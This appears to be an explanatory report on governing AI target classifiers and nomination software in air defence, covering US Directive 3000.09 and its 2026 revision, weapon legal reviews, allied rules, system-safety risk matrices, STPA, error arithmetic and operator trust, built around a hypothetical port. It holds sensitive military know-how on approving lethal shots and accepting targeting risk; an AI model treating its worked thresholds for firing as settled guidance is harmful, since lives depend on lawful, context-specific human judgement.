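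A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those approved. Monthly retraining on new pictures of the same drones probably doesn't require one, while adding crewed aircraft to the target list almost certainly does. Many possible changes fall between those cases, and a series of small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them prompting a review.

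In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't mention the duties to design for human judgment, test the weapon and review its legality, which are in other parts of the directive.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary until 3 September, 90 days later, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. DoD had published no replacement by early December 2026, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version, though DoD may have updated it without publishing the change.

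The order doesn't specify whether the update should loosen or tighten the rules. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

DoD revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A DoD official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible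 with the chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon in which AI began the attack would be autonomous and would need senior review unless exempt.

Congress may write some of these rules into law, and DoD could not then change them on its own. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would make the existing review process statutory. Under the bill, human judgment would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets. At the port, somebody would have to store those records beside the classifier, since a Link 16 message has no room for them.

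The draft would prohibit using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but not to select nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft as also prohibiting the use of lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This repeats a phrase that the directive leaves undefined, though the list of controls makes its meaning more specific.

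The draft has support in both parties. Its language, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the base text, mostly follows a bill from two senior Democrats and also borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's proposed *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* (Inside Unmanned Systems) reports that the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9 and that the House version separately orders updates to the policy on autonomous weapons. None of it was law in early December. *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* (Common Dreams) described the negotiations between the chambers as in the final stretch, so the provisions could still change or be dropped.

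### A program that ranks targets and fires nothing

Suppose the port installs a program that ranks tracks by threat and proposes a launcher for each. During a raid it ranks 60 tracks, and the officer has time to examine 12. The program can't send a firing order, but its ranking determines which 48 tracks the officer doesn't examine.

It is unclear whether the American directive covers such a program. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and it excludes unarmed platforms, which on its own would leave out the aircraft with the camera. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system covers those that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise selected targets. Ranking is therefore covered when it is part of a weapon system. The directive relies on DoD's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", which includes a weapon and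 the related equipment, services and personnel it needs to be self-sufficient. A battery that can fire without the ranking program doesn't strictly need it, though a crew facing 60 tracks might consider it necessary.

The program would not need senior review in either case, because the officer still selects the targets. The two cases differ in whether the port's owners would have to meet all the other requirements, including realistic operational tests, operator training and a legal review of the modification.

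Just Security sees the same problem with AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. These agents don't fit clearly into the directive's categories, and future autonomy may lie in a network of connected systems with no central weapon. DoD says Agent Network doesn't choose targets by itself, which supports the view that it isn't an autonomous weapon, but the network could still be part of a semi-autonomous one.

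Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye is a party to the protocol. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires such a review for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish the results, so outsiders rarely know what a review examined.

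One argument for leaving the ranking program out of weapon reviews is that it injures nobody. Staffs have always used maps, databases and binoculars to find targets, and these don't go through weapon reviews. If everything that influences an attack needed a review, lawyers would have to review weather forecasts and fuel planners too. Another argument is that weapon reviews deal with general questions, such as whether users can aim a weapon at a specific military target. The lawfulness of a particular attack depends on the facts that day, which commanders and their legal advisers already have to judge. A platform such as Maven, which many offices use for many purposes, may also have no single use for a lawyer to assess.

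On the other hand, Article 36 covers any "means or method of warfare", a broad phrase that includes more than explosive weapons. A standing procedure in which software picks the 12 tracks that an officer examines looks like a method of selecting targets. Unlike binoculars, the software ranks what it shows, and a legal adviser who checks one attack at a time would struggle to notice a bias in the ranking. If the program ranks low, slow aircraft too highly at night, it may put rescue helicopters near the top of the list for months, and each case will look like an isolated mistake. Somebody would have to examine the program as a whole to find the bias.

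The second argument is stronger when the program's output leads directly to a choice of what to attack and the officer has no independent way to check it. On that basis, the port's ranking program should undergo legal review with the battery, as a modification of the weapon system, but the fuel planner should not. This distinction is sensible, but no treaty text makes it, and governments that want to avoid a review can reasonably argue for the narrower reading.

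A lawyer reviewing the program would need much of the evidence in the assurance case, such as how often and in which conditions the program ranks harmless aircraft as threats, and what the officer can see. The lawyer could then approve the program with conditions, such as using it only while the civil corridor is closed. A review that relies on a classifier's error rate needs an expiry date, like the rest of the evidence, whereas a review of a conventional missile may remain valid for decades if nobody changes the missile or how forces use it.

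American legal reviews of counter-drone weapons are getting faster. Under a DoD memorandum reprinted in *United States: Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (The St Kitts Nevis Observer), reviews should generally finish within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the necessary information, and DoD's components are to share completed reviews. Hegseth had issued a "corrected copy" of recent counter-drone guidance by 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). For a learned classifier, the necessary information ought to include test results from the place where the unit will use the classifier.

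### British, NATO and EU rules

Britain avoids part of the problem by setting rules for AI as well as for weapons. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies across the ministry's use of AI. It would cover the fuel planner as well as the port's ranking program, even if British lawyers decided that the ranking program wasn't a weapon.

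JSP 936 makes a named person in each major defence organisation, the Responsible AI Senior Officer, answerable for how it applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. From planning to withdrawal from service, project teams have to identify their system's risks, including ethical ones, and gather evidence that it is dependable. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, and riskier uses need approval at a higher level. For the port, these rules would make clear who must act when the classifier starts to drift, a responsibility that the American rules divide among several programme managers. But the policy doesn't set a pass mark for a classifier, and a senior officer with dozens of projects depends on what the teams report.

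Britain continues to conduct Article 36 legal reviews of new weapons. Its policy also calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

NATO has made more progress on AI principles than on certification. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. In 2022 the allies created a review board, which set out to write a certification standard for responsible AI by the end of 2023. The revised strategy of July 2024 still listed an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and evaluating AI as a goal. These commitments don't oblige one ally to accept another's test results. A British officer may know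 that the owners of an American classifier endorse reliability without knowing how often it mistakes helicopters for drones.

The European Union's AI Act adds little here, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. At a shared site, however, the same system may also have a civilian use. If the port is in an EU country and the civil harbour authority begins using the classifier to warn airliners about drones, the Act covers that use, while the military use remains excluded. The duties would be heavier if the civilian use counted as high-risk.

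### Allies on one network

NATO's operational command acquired a version of Maven in 2025, so allies with different rules are already likely to see the output of the same software. Suppose the port is an American base and a British frigate offshore shares its network. During a raid, the American ranking program puts a track at the top of its list, the base's software marks it "hostile", and the network recommends that the frigate fire because it is better placed to hit the target.

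The arrangement may not need senior review on the American side, because the exemption for local defence includes networked defence in which the weapon is away from the installation it protects. But the ship and missile are British, so the captain has to follow British rules of engagement and the law that binds Britain. British lawyers will have reviewed the missile. They are less likely to have reviewed the practice of firing it based on a label from an American classifier that they didn't test. Accepting such a label once in an emergency is hardly adopting a new method of warfare, but a standing arrangement to fire on those labels is much closer to it.

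The allies could all follow the strictest rule on the network. If Britain requires one of its own officers to confirm each target's identity and this takes 20 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres per second gets a kilometre closer. With an eight-kilometre firing zone, that may be tolerable for one drone but not for thirty if the same officer must check them in turn. The Americans would also give up speed that their own rules allow.

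Alternatively, the allies could share the data while each country keeps the authority to fire its own weapons. The frigate would show the track as "suspect" until a British officer confirmed it. This respects both sets of rules, but the two crews see different identities for the same object. The base may assign the target to the frigate and turn to the next one while the frigate is still waiting for confirmation. As with any other refused command, the frigate has to report the delay to the base at once, and the base needs another launcher ready. Engineers should test that exchange as carefully as the track messages, because if nobody has programmed a national restriction into the network, the crews will first discover it when a missile doesn't launch.

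Suppliers can impose limits of their own. In February 2026, DoD and Anthropic disagreed over terms that included a limit on using the company's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on uses that it considered unsafe or harmful, while DoD held that it should be free to use the software for any lawful purpose.

The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or materially change without approval an AI system that forces depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although the White House allows waivers of up to a year. An ally that buys the same model under its own contract may have different terms, so a planning agent could do a task for the base but refuse it on the frigate.

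Updates to the American software cause a less obvious problem, because each new version may invalidate the evidence that British reviewers relied on. The base could notify its allies of each update and share its regression test results, if secrecy rules and the vendor's contract allow it. Until the British have examined those results, the frigate could keep receiving labels from the old version, or treat each label from the new one as a prompt to check again with its own sensors.

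## Assessing the risk of a mission

The port's classifier now has test results, approvals and a legal review, but the commander still has to decide whether to use it tonight, with this crew and in this weather. People often use "the risk" to mean any of three assessments that inform this decision. Safety engineers assess how a design might accidentally kill people or destroy equipment over its service life. Commanders weigh the dangers of one mission against what it should achieve. Before an attack, staff also estimate the harm it may do to civilians, which American forces call collateral damage estimation.

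The three can differ for the same missile. An interlock may keep the design risk low by making an accidental launch very unlikely. The commander may also judge that stopping a raid justifies the danger to the crew. But if the missile hits its target over the town, debris may fall on houses, and somebody has to estimate that risk for this shot.

### The design standard and its matrix

American programmes assess design risk with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists a 2023 amendment as the current edition. The standard defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment.

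A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could cause someone to miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible. Because one death is enough for the top rating, shooting down a helicopter with four people aboard is rated the same as shooting down an airliner with 200.

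Probability has five levels, from frequent, meaning likely to happen often in the life of an item, to improbable, which engineers generally take as less than one in a million. A sixth level, eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, so training and warnings cannot justify it. Engineers read the level of risk from a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
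|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of risk determines who may accept it. Under the Department of Defense's engineering instruction *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the programme manager can accept low and medium risks. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept serious risks, and the component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a military service, can accept high risks. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree.

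The standard also ranks remedies, starting with designing the hazard out, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. At the port, the launch interlock is an engineered feature, and the officer's habit of checking the flight plan is a procedure.

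Commanders use a similar matrix for missions. The Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026) also combines severity with probability, but its catastrophic class includes mission failure and its levels run from low to extremely high. "High" is the worst level in the design matrix but only the second worst in the sample matrix for missions, so a commander who finds "high" in the classifier's safety file could easily mistake it for the second-worst level. The Air Force lets each command decide who may accept each level of mission risk, as long as greater risks go to more senior people.

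The 2023 amendment brought civilian harm into the design standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces this change to a DoD plan that called for features such as aborting a missile after launch or adjusting the size of its explosion. The changes Hales lists affect definitions and requirements, not the severity and probability tables. A design review can therefore check that the port's missile has an abort command, but staff must still estimate who lives beneath tonight's flight path. Their estimate also depends on whether the target is labelled correctly. If the "drone" is really a rescue helicopter, a count of people on the ground leaves out the four people on board.

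### How much authority the software has

Engineers can estimate how often a wheel bearing fails from records of thousands of similar bearings. The Department of Defense acknowledges that they can't do this for software, because each program is specific to its use. Some analysts respond by assuming that the software will fail. According to a 2018 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, analysts typically set the probability of software failure to 1 in fault trees, which are diagrams that combine the failures needed to cause an accident. If an officer catches 90 per cent of a classifier's false labels, the fault tree then gives a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken approval, however accurate the classifier is.

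MIL-STD-882E sorts software into five categories by how much control it has, and requires more work on software with more control. The table lists the work required when a mishap could be catastrophic.

| Category | Example at the port | Required work, besides in-depth safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nobody can safely intervene | The classifier's label fires the battery | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code |
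| 2. Semi-autonomous: there is time to intervene | The battery fires unless the officer cancels | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system completes the command, with independent safeguards | The officer approves each shot after checking the radio code and flight plan | Analyse requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting | The classifier suggests where to point a second camera | Analyse requirements and architecture |
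| 5. No safety impact | A program sorts old training videos | None, and no safety tests |

"Semi-autonomous" means something different here than in DoD's directive on autonomous weapons, which would class the second battery in the table as autonomous.

Human approval alone doesn't put the classifier in the third category, which calls for redundant, independent safeguards. An officer who sees only the classifier's label can't provide an independent safeguard. The second category also covers displays that require an operator to act immediately to prevent a mishap, which may more accurately describe a crew's situation during a raid.

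The required analysis works better for ordinary programs than for machine-learned ones. The standard's definition of software includes data, so it arguably covers a neural network's weights, but an analyst can't tell from reading several million weights when the network will mistake a helicopter for a drone.

If a programme leaves the analysis of category 1 or 2 software incomplete, it must record a high risk for a potentially catastrophic mishap. The manager must then pay for the missing work or ask the acquisition executive to accept the risk. For category 4 software, the same omission counts as a medium risk, which the manager can accept without the users' agreement. A manager who is behind schedule therefore has a reason to describe the classifier as merely influential (category 4), so somebody outside the programme should check that choice.

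Older software may also need to move to a different category. The Department of Defense recommends re-evaluating the categories when legacy functions become part of a larger group of systems. In 1994 the command post's software displayed an identity that an officer had typed in. If it now passes a classifier's label to the battery, it has more influence over the shot, even though its code is the same.

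DoD knows that MIL-STD-882E needs work. Hales reports that it screened 31 outside standards for a replacement and rejected the only viable candidate, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. A new edition was to follow only if the working group recommended it and DoD's standards council agreed. Kapusta and colleagues have already widened the definition of harm for AI to include damage to society and to mission outcomes, so an agent that sends fuel to the wrong island has caused harm even if nobody is hurt.

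### The same software in four conditions

A learned component's failure rate depends on where and how people use it, so one probability level can't describe it. Take a regional headquarters, responsible for the port and the coast around it, whose software nominates 200 ground targets a day. If 5 per cent are wrong, the software makes 10 errors a day. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of them let 2 through, and reviewers who catch 40 per cent let 6 through. In general,

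errors let through = N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of nominations, e is the share that are wrong and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The rates here are assumptions. How many errors real operators catch at speed is a matter for experiment.

Suppose the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time on open ground but 12 per cent in towns, where walls and parked lorries hide parts of a launcher. Suppose also that the reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when a good data link lets them see the images, but 40 per cent when a poor link limits them to the text labels.

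| Terrain | Good link | Poor link |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 2 errors a day | 6 errors a day |
| Town | 4.8 errors a day | 14.4 errors a day |

The last figure is more than seven times the first, even though the software is the same. A commander could not tell this from the version number and a passed regression test.

Relying on averages can also understate the risk. If the four conditions are equally common, the headquarters lets through an average of 6.8 errors a day. But buildings that hide launchers may also block radio signals. If half the days combine open ground with a good link and the other half combine towns with a poor one, the average rises to (2 + 14.4) / 2 = 8.2. The average error rate and average catch rate are unchanged, so a planner who used only those averages would still get 6.8.

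If one in every 100 errors let through ends in a mistaken strike, the best condition produces about 7 such strikes a year and the worst about 53. The risk matrix is too coarse to show this difference, because both rates count as frequent and both are high risks if people could die. Severity also depends on the mission. On an empty training range, where the worst result might be a destroyed plywood lorry, the same software and error rate would produce only a medium risk.

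Engineers can partly solve this within the standard. The Department of Defense allows them to assess an "event risk" for a particular configuration during a test, demonstration or fielding, and one system may need several such assessments. The headquarters could write separate ones for open ground and towns, and for good and poor links. It would also need someone to notice when operations had moved from one set of conditions to another.

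### Looking for unsafe commands

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions without estimating how often parts fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it from the idea that many accidents happen because a system's controls are inadequate, even when every component works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Finally, they identify commands that could be unsafe and work out how each might come about.

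At the port, the losses include shooting down a harmless aircraft and letting a drone hit the fuel store. The commander controls the battery's firing mode, the officer approves tracks, and the command post sends orders to the launchers. Tracks, labels and replies travel the other way. STPA covers four ways a command can be unsafe.

| Unsafe command | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | No order to fire at a real drone | A score just below the threshold appears as "unknown" |
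| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | An order to fire at a helicopter | The screen doesn't show that "helicopter" scored almost as high |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The battery fires after the target has turned towards the civil corridor | The track is 12 seconds old and shows no age |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Automatic fire stays on after the raid | Nobody tells the battery that the corridor has reopened |

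In the last row, the classifier and the missile may both work as specified. A failure-rate matrix has no obvious place for this case because no part has failed. Engineers using STPA find a missing message and then derive a requirement from it. They might require automatic fire to expire after 15 minutes unless the commander renews it, and have testers reopen the corridor during a simulated raid.

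The method also suits the nominations example. An analyst would ask how reviewers know that the link has deteriorated, and might find that the screen does not warn them when images are missing. The headquarters could then reject nominations that lack an image, or send them to a slower review.

STPA doesn't show whether 2 errors or 14.4 will get through in a day. It can also produce hundreds of scenarios without ranking them, and it depends on the analysts drawing every important connection. An analyst who forgets the telephone line to the rescue service won't ask what happens when it is busy. STPA therefore works best for finding hazards, with trials to measure how often the important ones arise. MIL-STD-882E allows this because it requires a systematic search covering software, interfaces and people, but doesn't prescribe one technique.

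According to Leveson, an early STPA of the American missile defence system found so many ways to launch an interceptor by mistake that engineers spent six months fixing them before deployment. She is describing her own method, but the system is much like the port's. The Department of Defense now includes STPA in its methods for planning tests of autonomous systems. Its guidebook excludes human decision aids that don't physically act, such as the headquarters' nomination software, but the same analysis would work for that software.

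### Before launch and during the mission

Civil aviation has a more developed method for deciding whether a particular uncrewed flight is safe enough, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The operator first scores the danger to people on the ground, based on the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Measures such as a parachute or a less busy route can lower these scores. The two resulting scores determine an assurance level from I to VI, and at higher levels the operator must provide stronger evidence about the aircraft, its crew and its procedures.

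For example, an aircraft up to three metres across and flying at up to 35 metres per second starts with a ground score of 5 over an area with just under 500 people per square kilometre, and 3 over an area with fewer than five. If the chance of meeting crewed aircraft is low and nothing else changes the scores, the flight over the more populated area needs assurance level IV and the other needs only level II. For the same reason, the port could send its camera aircraft over the sea instead of across the town.

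SORA has been used extensively in practice, because European and British regulators authorise civil flights with versions of it. But it covers crashes and collisions, not whether the camera's classifier is right, and it excludes payloads that add their own dangers, such as weapons. Its population figures also don't help predict where an enemy will jam a data link.

A risk estimate made before launch can go out of date within minutes. NASA researchers have flown small drones with software that recalculates the danger to people below as the aircraft's condition, position and wind change. These were test flights in which nobody was trying to deceive the software. Military crews also reassess risk during real missions. The Department of the Air Force emphasises "real-time" risk management in its 2026 revision and describes such decisions as typically "informal mental assessments".

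The headquarters could do better than that with simple arithmetic. A 12-hour mission should produce 100 nominations, of which 5 are wrong. With a good link, the commander expects one error to get through and sets a limit of 1.5. After 25 nominations the link deteriorates. The expected total is now

25 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 75 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5

Each further nomination adds 0.03 expected errors, so the headquarters can process 41 more before it exceeds the limit. The commander could stop there, restore the images or accept the greater risk openly.

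A live estimate is misleading if it relies on the number of nominations that reviewers reject, which is the easiest measurement to collect. Over a full day on open ground, reviewers reject 8 of the 10 wrong nominations when they have a good link, but only 4 when the link is poor. On a screen that counted rejections, the software would appear to improve even as the number of wrong nominations let through rose from 2 to 6.

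Staff could measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors among the nominations and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 8 of 20, the best estimate is 40 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That range is too wide to guide fine adjustments during one mission, though it would rule out the planned 80 per cent. Staff must also make sure a planted target can never reach a launcher.

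### The risk of not using it

Delay and refusal also carry risks. While the port waits for another 2,000 trials, a drone that the classifier would have recognised may hit the fuel store. The Department of the Air Force tells its personnel not to use risk management to hold up necessary action, and DoD's ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons reflects a similar urgency. The design standard accounts for these risks poorly because it treats mishaps as unintentional. A safety file may therefore include the danger of shooting down a helicopter by mistake but omit the danger of a successful enemy attack, which is deliberate.

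Using AI isn't necessarily safer. The headquarters first has to compare it with what the staff would otherwise do. Suppose that without the software the staff nominate 60 targets a day, get 8 per cent wrong and catch 80 per cent of the errors. They would find 55.2 genuine targets a day and let 0.96 errors through. The software finds 190 genuine targets a day. If reviewers approve every correct nomination, it adds 134.8 genuine targets a day. It also adds 1.04 errors a day if reviewers catch 80 per cent of its errors, or 5.04 if they catch 40 per cent.

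The software has a lower error rate than the staff (5 per cent against 8), but more errors get through because it makes many more nominations. Using it is worthwhile only if one mistaken strike does less than about 130 times as much harm as leaving one genuine target alone. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of errors, the limit falls to about 27 times. A launcher about to fire at the port could do great harm if left alone for an hour, while a warehouse could probably wait a week. Attacks on genuine targets may also kill people nearby, so the comparison must include the civilian harm from 134.8 additional attacks.

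The software and the staff need testing in the same conditions. Comparing the software's results on clear days with those of tired staff at night would be unfair, as would counting only the software's errors. The headquarters should also record who bears each risk, because faster strikes may protect its own crews while increasing the risk to people living near the targets. A favourable risk assessment cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, and the Department of the Air Force explicitly bars its personnel from using risk management to justify breaking the law.

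Comparing only full use with no use also leaves out some of the best choices, such as using the software but keeping to 60 nominations a day. The software would then make 3 errors a day, and reviewers with the time and images to catch 80 per cent of them would let 0.6 through, compared with 0.96 today. The staff would gain little speed at first, but could raise the limit once they had measured how many errors reviewers catch at a faster pace.

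## What shapes operators' trust

The port's identification officer has to accept or reject each label the classifier produces, whatever the commander decides about a mission. People use "trust" to mean several things involved in this decision. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as marking a track hostile because the classifier labelled it "attack drone". Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and most of the tests described so far are meant to measure it.

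Operators' reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. An officer who doubts the classifier may still accept its labels when 30 tracks arrive at once. Another officer may think highly of it but leave it off because starting it takes longer than reading the radar. Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance.

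People misuse a system when they rely on it more than its performance justifies, and disuse it when they reject help they should accept. In one of Lee and See's examples of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene, so the ship drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. At the port, misuse could kill a helicopter crew, and disuse could let a drone reach the fuel store.

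### A threshold for accepting a recommendation

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how well a system performs in the case at hand. A simple decision rule shows what this requires. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is right, B the gain from accepting it if it is right, and C the loss from accepting it if it is wrong. Both are relative to rejecting it. On average, accepting is worthwhile when

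pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken shot does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the officer should approve a shot only if the target is at least 90 per cent likely to be hostile (9 / (1 + 9)). A "hostile" label alone is well below that threshold on a quiet day, when 39 per cent of such labels are right, and just below it in a large raid, when 89 per cent are right.

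The threshold is much lower for pointing a second camera at the object. If a wasted look does a quarter as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 per cent, and the officer should accept the label in both situations. How far a crew should trust the classifier therefore depends on what the crew will do with its output.

The officer can also seek more evidence before deciding. Suppose all the wrongly labelled objects are aircraft, 5 per cent of them fail to answer the coded radio query, and hostile drones never answer it. Silence then multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 20. On the quiet day those odds were 190 to 294, so the chance rises from 39 to about 93 per cent, which is above the threshold. (The check wouldn't help with gulls, which never answer.)

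Someone has to choose B and C, preferably before a raid, and reasonable commanders will make different choices. The rule also applies only to lawful options.

A crew's trust can be right on average and still produce bad decisions. Suppose a classifier produces half its labels by day, when 98 per cent are right, and half at night, when 70 per cent are. An officer who believes the classifier is always 84 per cent accurate is right about the average but will reject every label, including the daylight ones, which exceed the 90 per cent threshold. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Trust should also be specific to a function and a time. The officer might trust the software to follow an object but not to label it, and might trust the software less in the week after it is retrained.

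### What raises and lowers trust

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, combined the results of earlier studies to estimate which factors affect trust most. Some studies gave correlations between trust and another factor, on a scale from −1 to 1. Others compared groups, and for these the effect size, d, is the difference between the groups' average trust in standard deviations.

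| Factor | Correlation with trust (number of studies) | Effect size, d (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's other attributes, such as personality and closeness | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment, including the task and team | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Human characteristics | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |

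If trust scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.71 means the average person with the better-performing robot trusts it more than about 76 per cent of people trust the worse one. A correlation of 0.34 corresponds to only about 12 per cent of the variation in trust, so people who see similar performance may still trust a robot to very different degrees.

The result for human characteristics comes from two experiments, one with an effect of almost zero and the other with a large negative effect of −0.88, so it does not show that people are all alike. Hancock and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to a lack of research. A later meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, identified significant factors in all three groups: the human, the robot and the context. In 2016, researchers extended the 2011 work to all kinds of automation and found an average effect of 0.48 and an average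 correlation of 0.34.

These figures show what changes trust, but higher trust isn't always better. A new display that raises trust by half a standard deviation would help a crew that underrates its classifier but harm one that already accepts too many wrong labels.

**Errors and their timing.** In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people used a system that was 75 to 80 per cent efficient. Their trust rose steadily, fell when faults occurred and recovered soon afterwards. Trust is less likely to recover when people can stop using a system. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of crews will see at least one error in their first ten labels, so two crews with identical equipment may begin with very different opinions of it. A crew that switches the classifier off after an early error won't see the long run of correct labels that would have followed.

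*How Can I Trust You*, a study of risk and failures in automated driving, describes a feedback loop in which people's view of a system's performance influences their trust, and their trust influences how they use the system. A driver who relies on the system switches it on and watches the road less. An officer who watches the classifier less will notice fewer of its errors, and may trust it more for that reason alone.

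**Predictability.** The US military sent a robot called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007, but according to Hancock and colleagues, soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. By contrast, a bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts. These are anecdotes, and the second shows affection more clearly than sound judgement about when to rely on the robot. But the soldiers' objection to SWORDS was reasonable, because they couldn't plan around a fault that might appear at any moment. If the port's classifier fails only when the sun is directly behind an object, the crew can ignore its output at sunset and use it for the rest of the day. They couldn't do this if errors occurred randomly at the same overall rate.

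Workload and self-confidence both affect trust. An officer with a heavy workload may accept a classifier's labels without checking them, or may stop using a program that needs constant attention. An officer who overrates his or her own eyesight may reject a classifier that is more accurate than anyone on the watch.

**Training and experience.** Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*, reviewed 127 studies and sorted the differences they found in trust into three layers. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a paper on electricity grid operators, describes dispositional trust as a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust as dependent on current circumstances, and learned trust as the result of experience with the system.

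Training can change learned trust most directly. If instructors replay the classifier's failures at dusk and in rain as well as its successes, the crew learns the conditions in which it works reliably, rather than only that it works. However, Hancock and colleagues list training and operational experience among the subjects with too little research. It is also unclear how far trust carries over from one kind of technology to another. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak and colleagues, 2017) compared trust in several consumer technologies among young adults, military participants and older adults, because earlier work had not compared domains within one study. An officer's trust in a car's navigation system may be a poor guide to how much he or she will trust a target classifier.

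**Team and command climate.** Operators' trust can also depend on what they hear about a system from other people. Hancock and colleagues report that some military robots never left their boxes, often because they had a bad reputation or seemed complicated. For example, if a sergeant tells a watch that a classifier mistook a gull for a drone, that story could influence the whole watch more than 230 successful trials would.

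RUSI argues that trust depends on the surrounding organisation, including its command structure, culture and training, as well as on a model's inputs, process and outputs. It considers the organisation the most difficult of these dimensions and perhaps the most important. Commanders need to understand a system well enough to challenge it. At the port, the commander could show that challenges are welcome by thanking an officer who stops a shot to check a label, even if the label turns out to be right.

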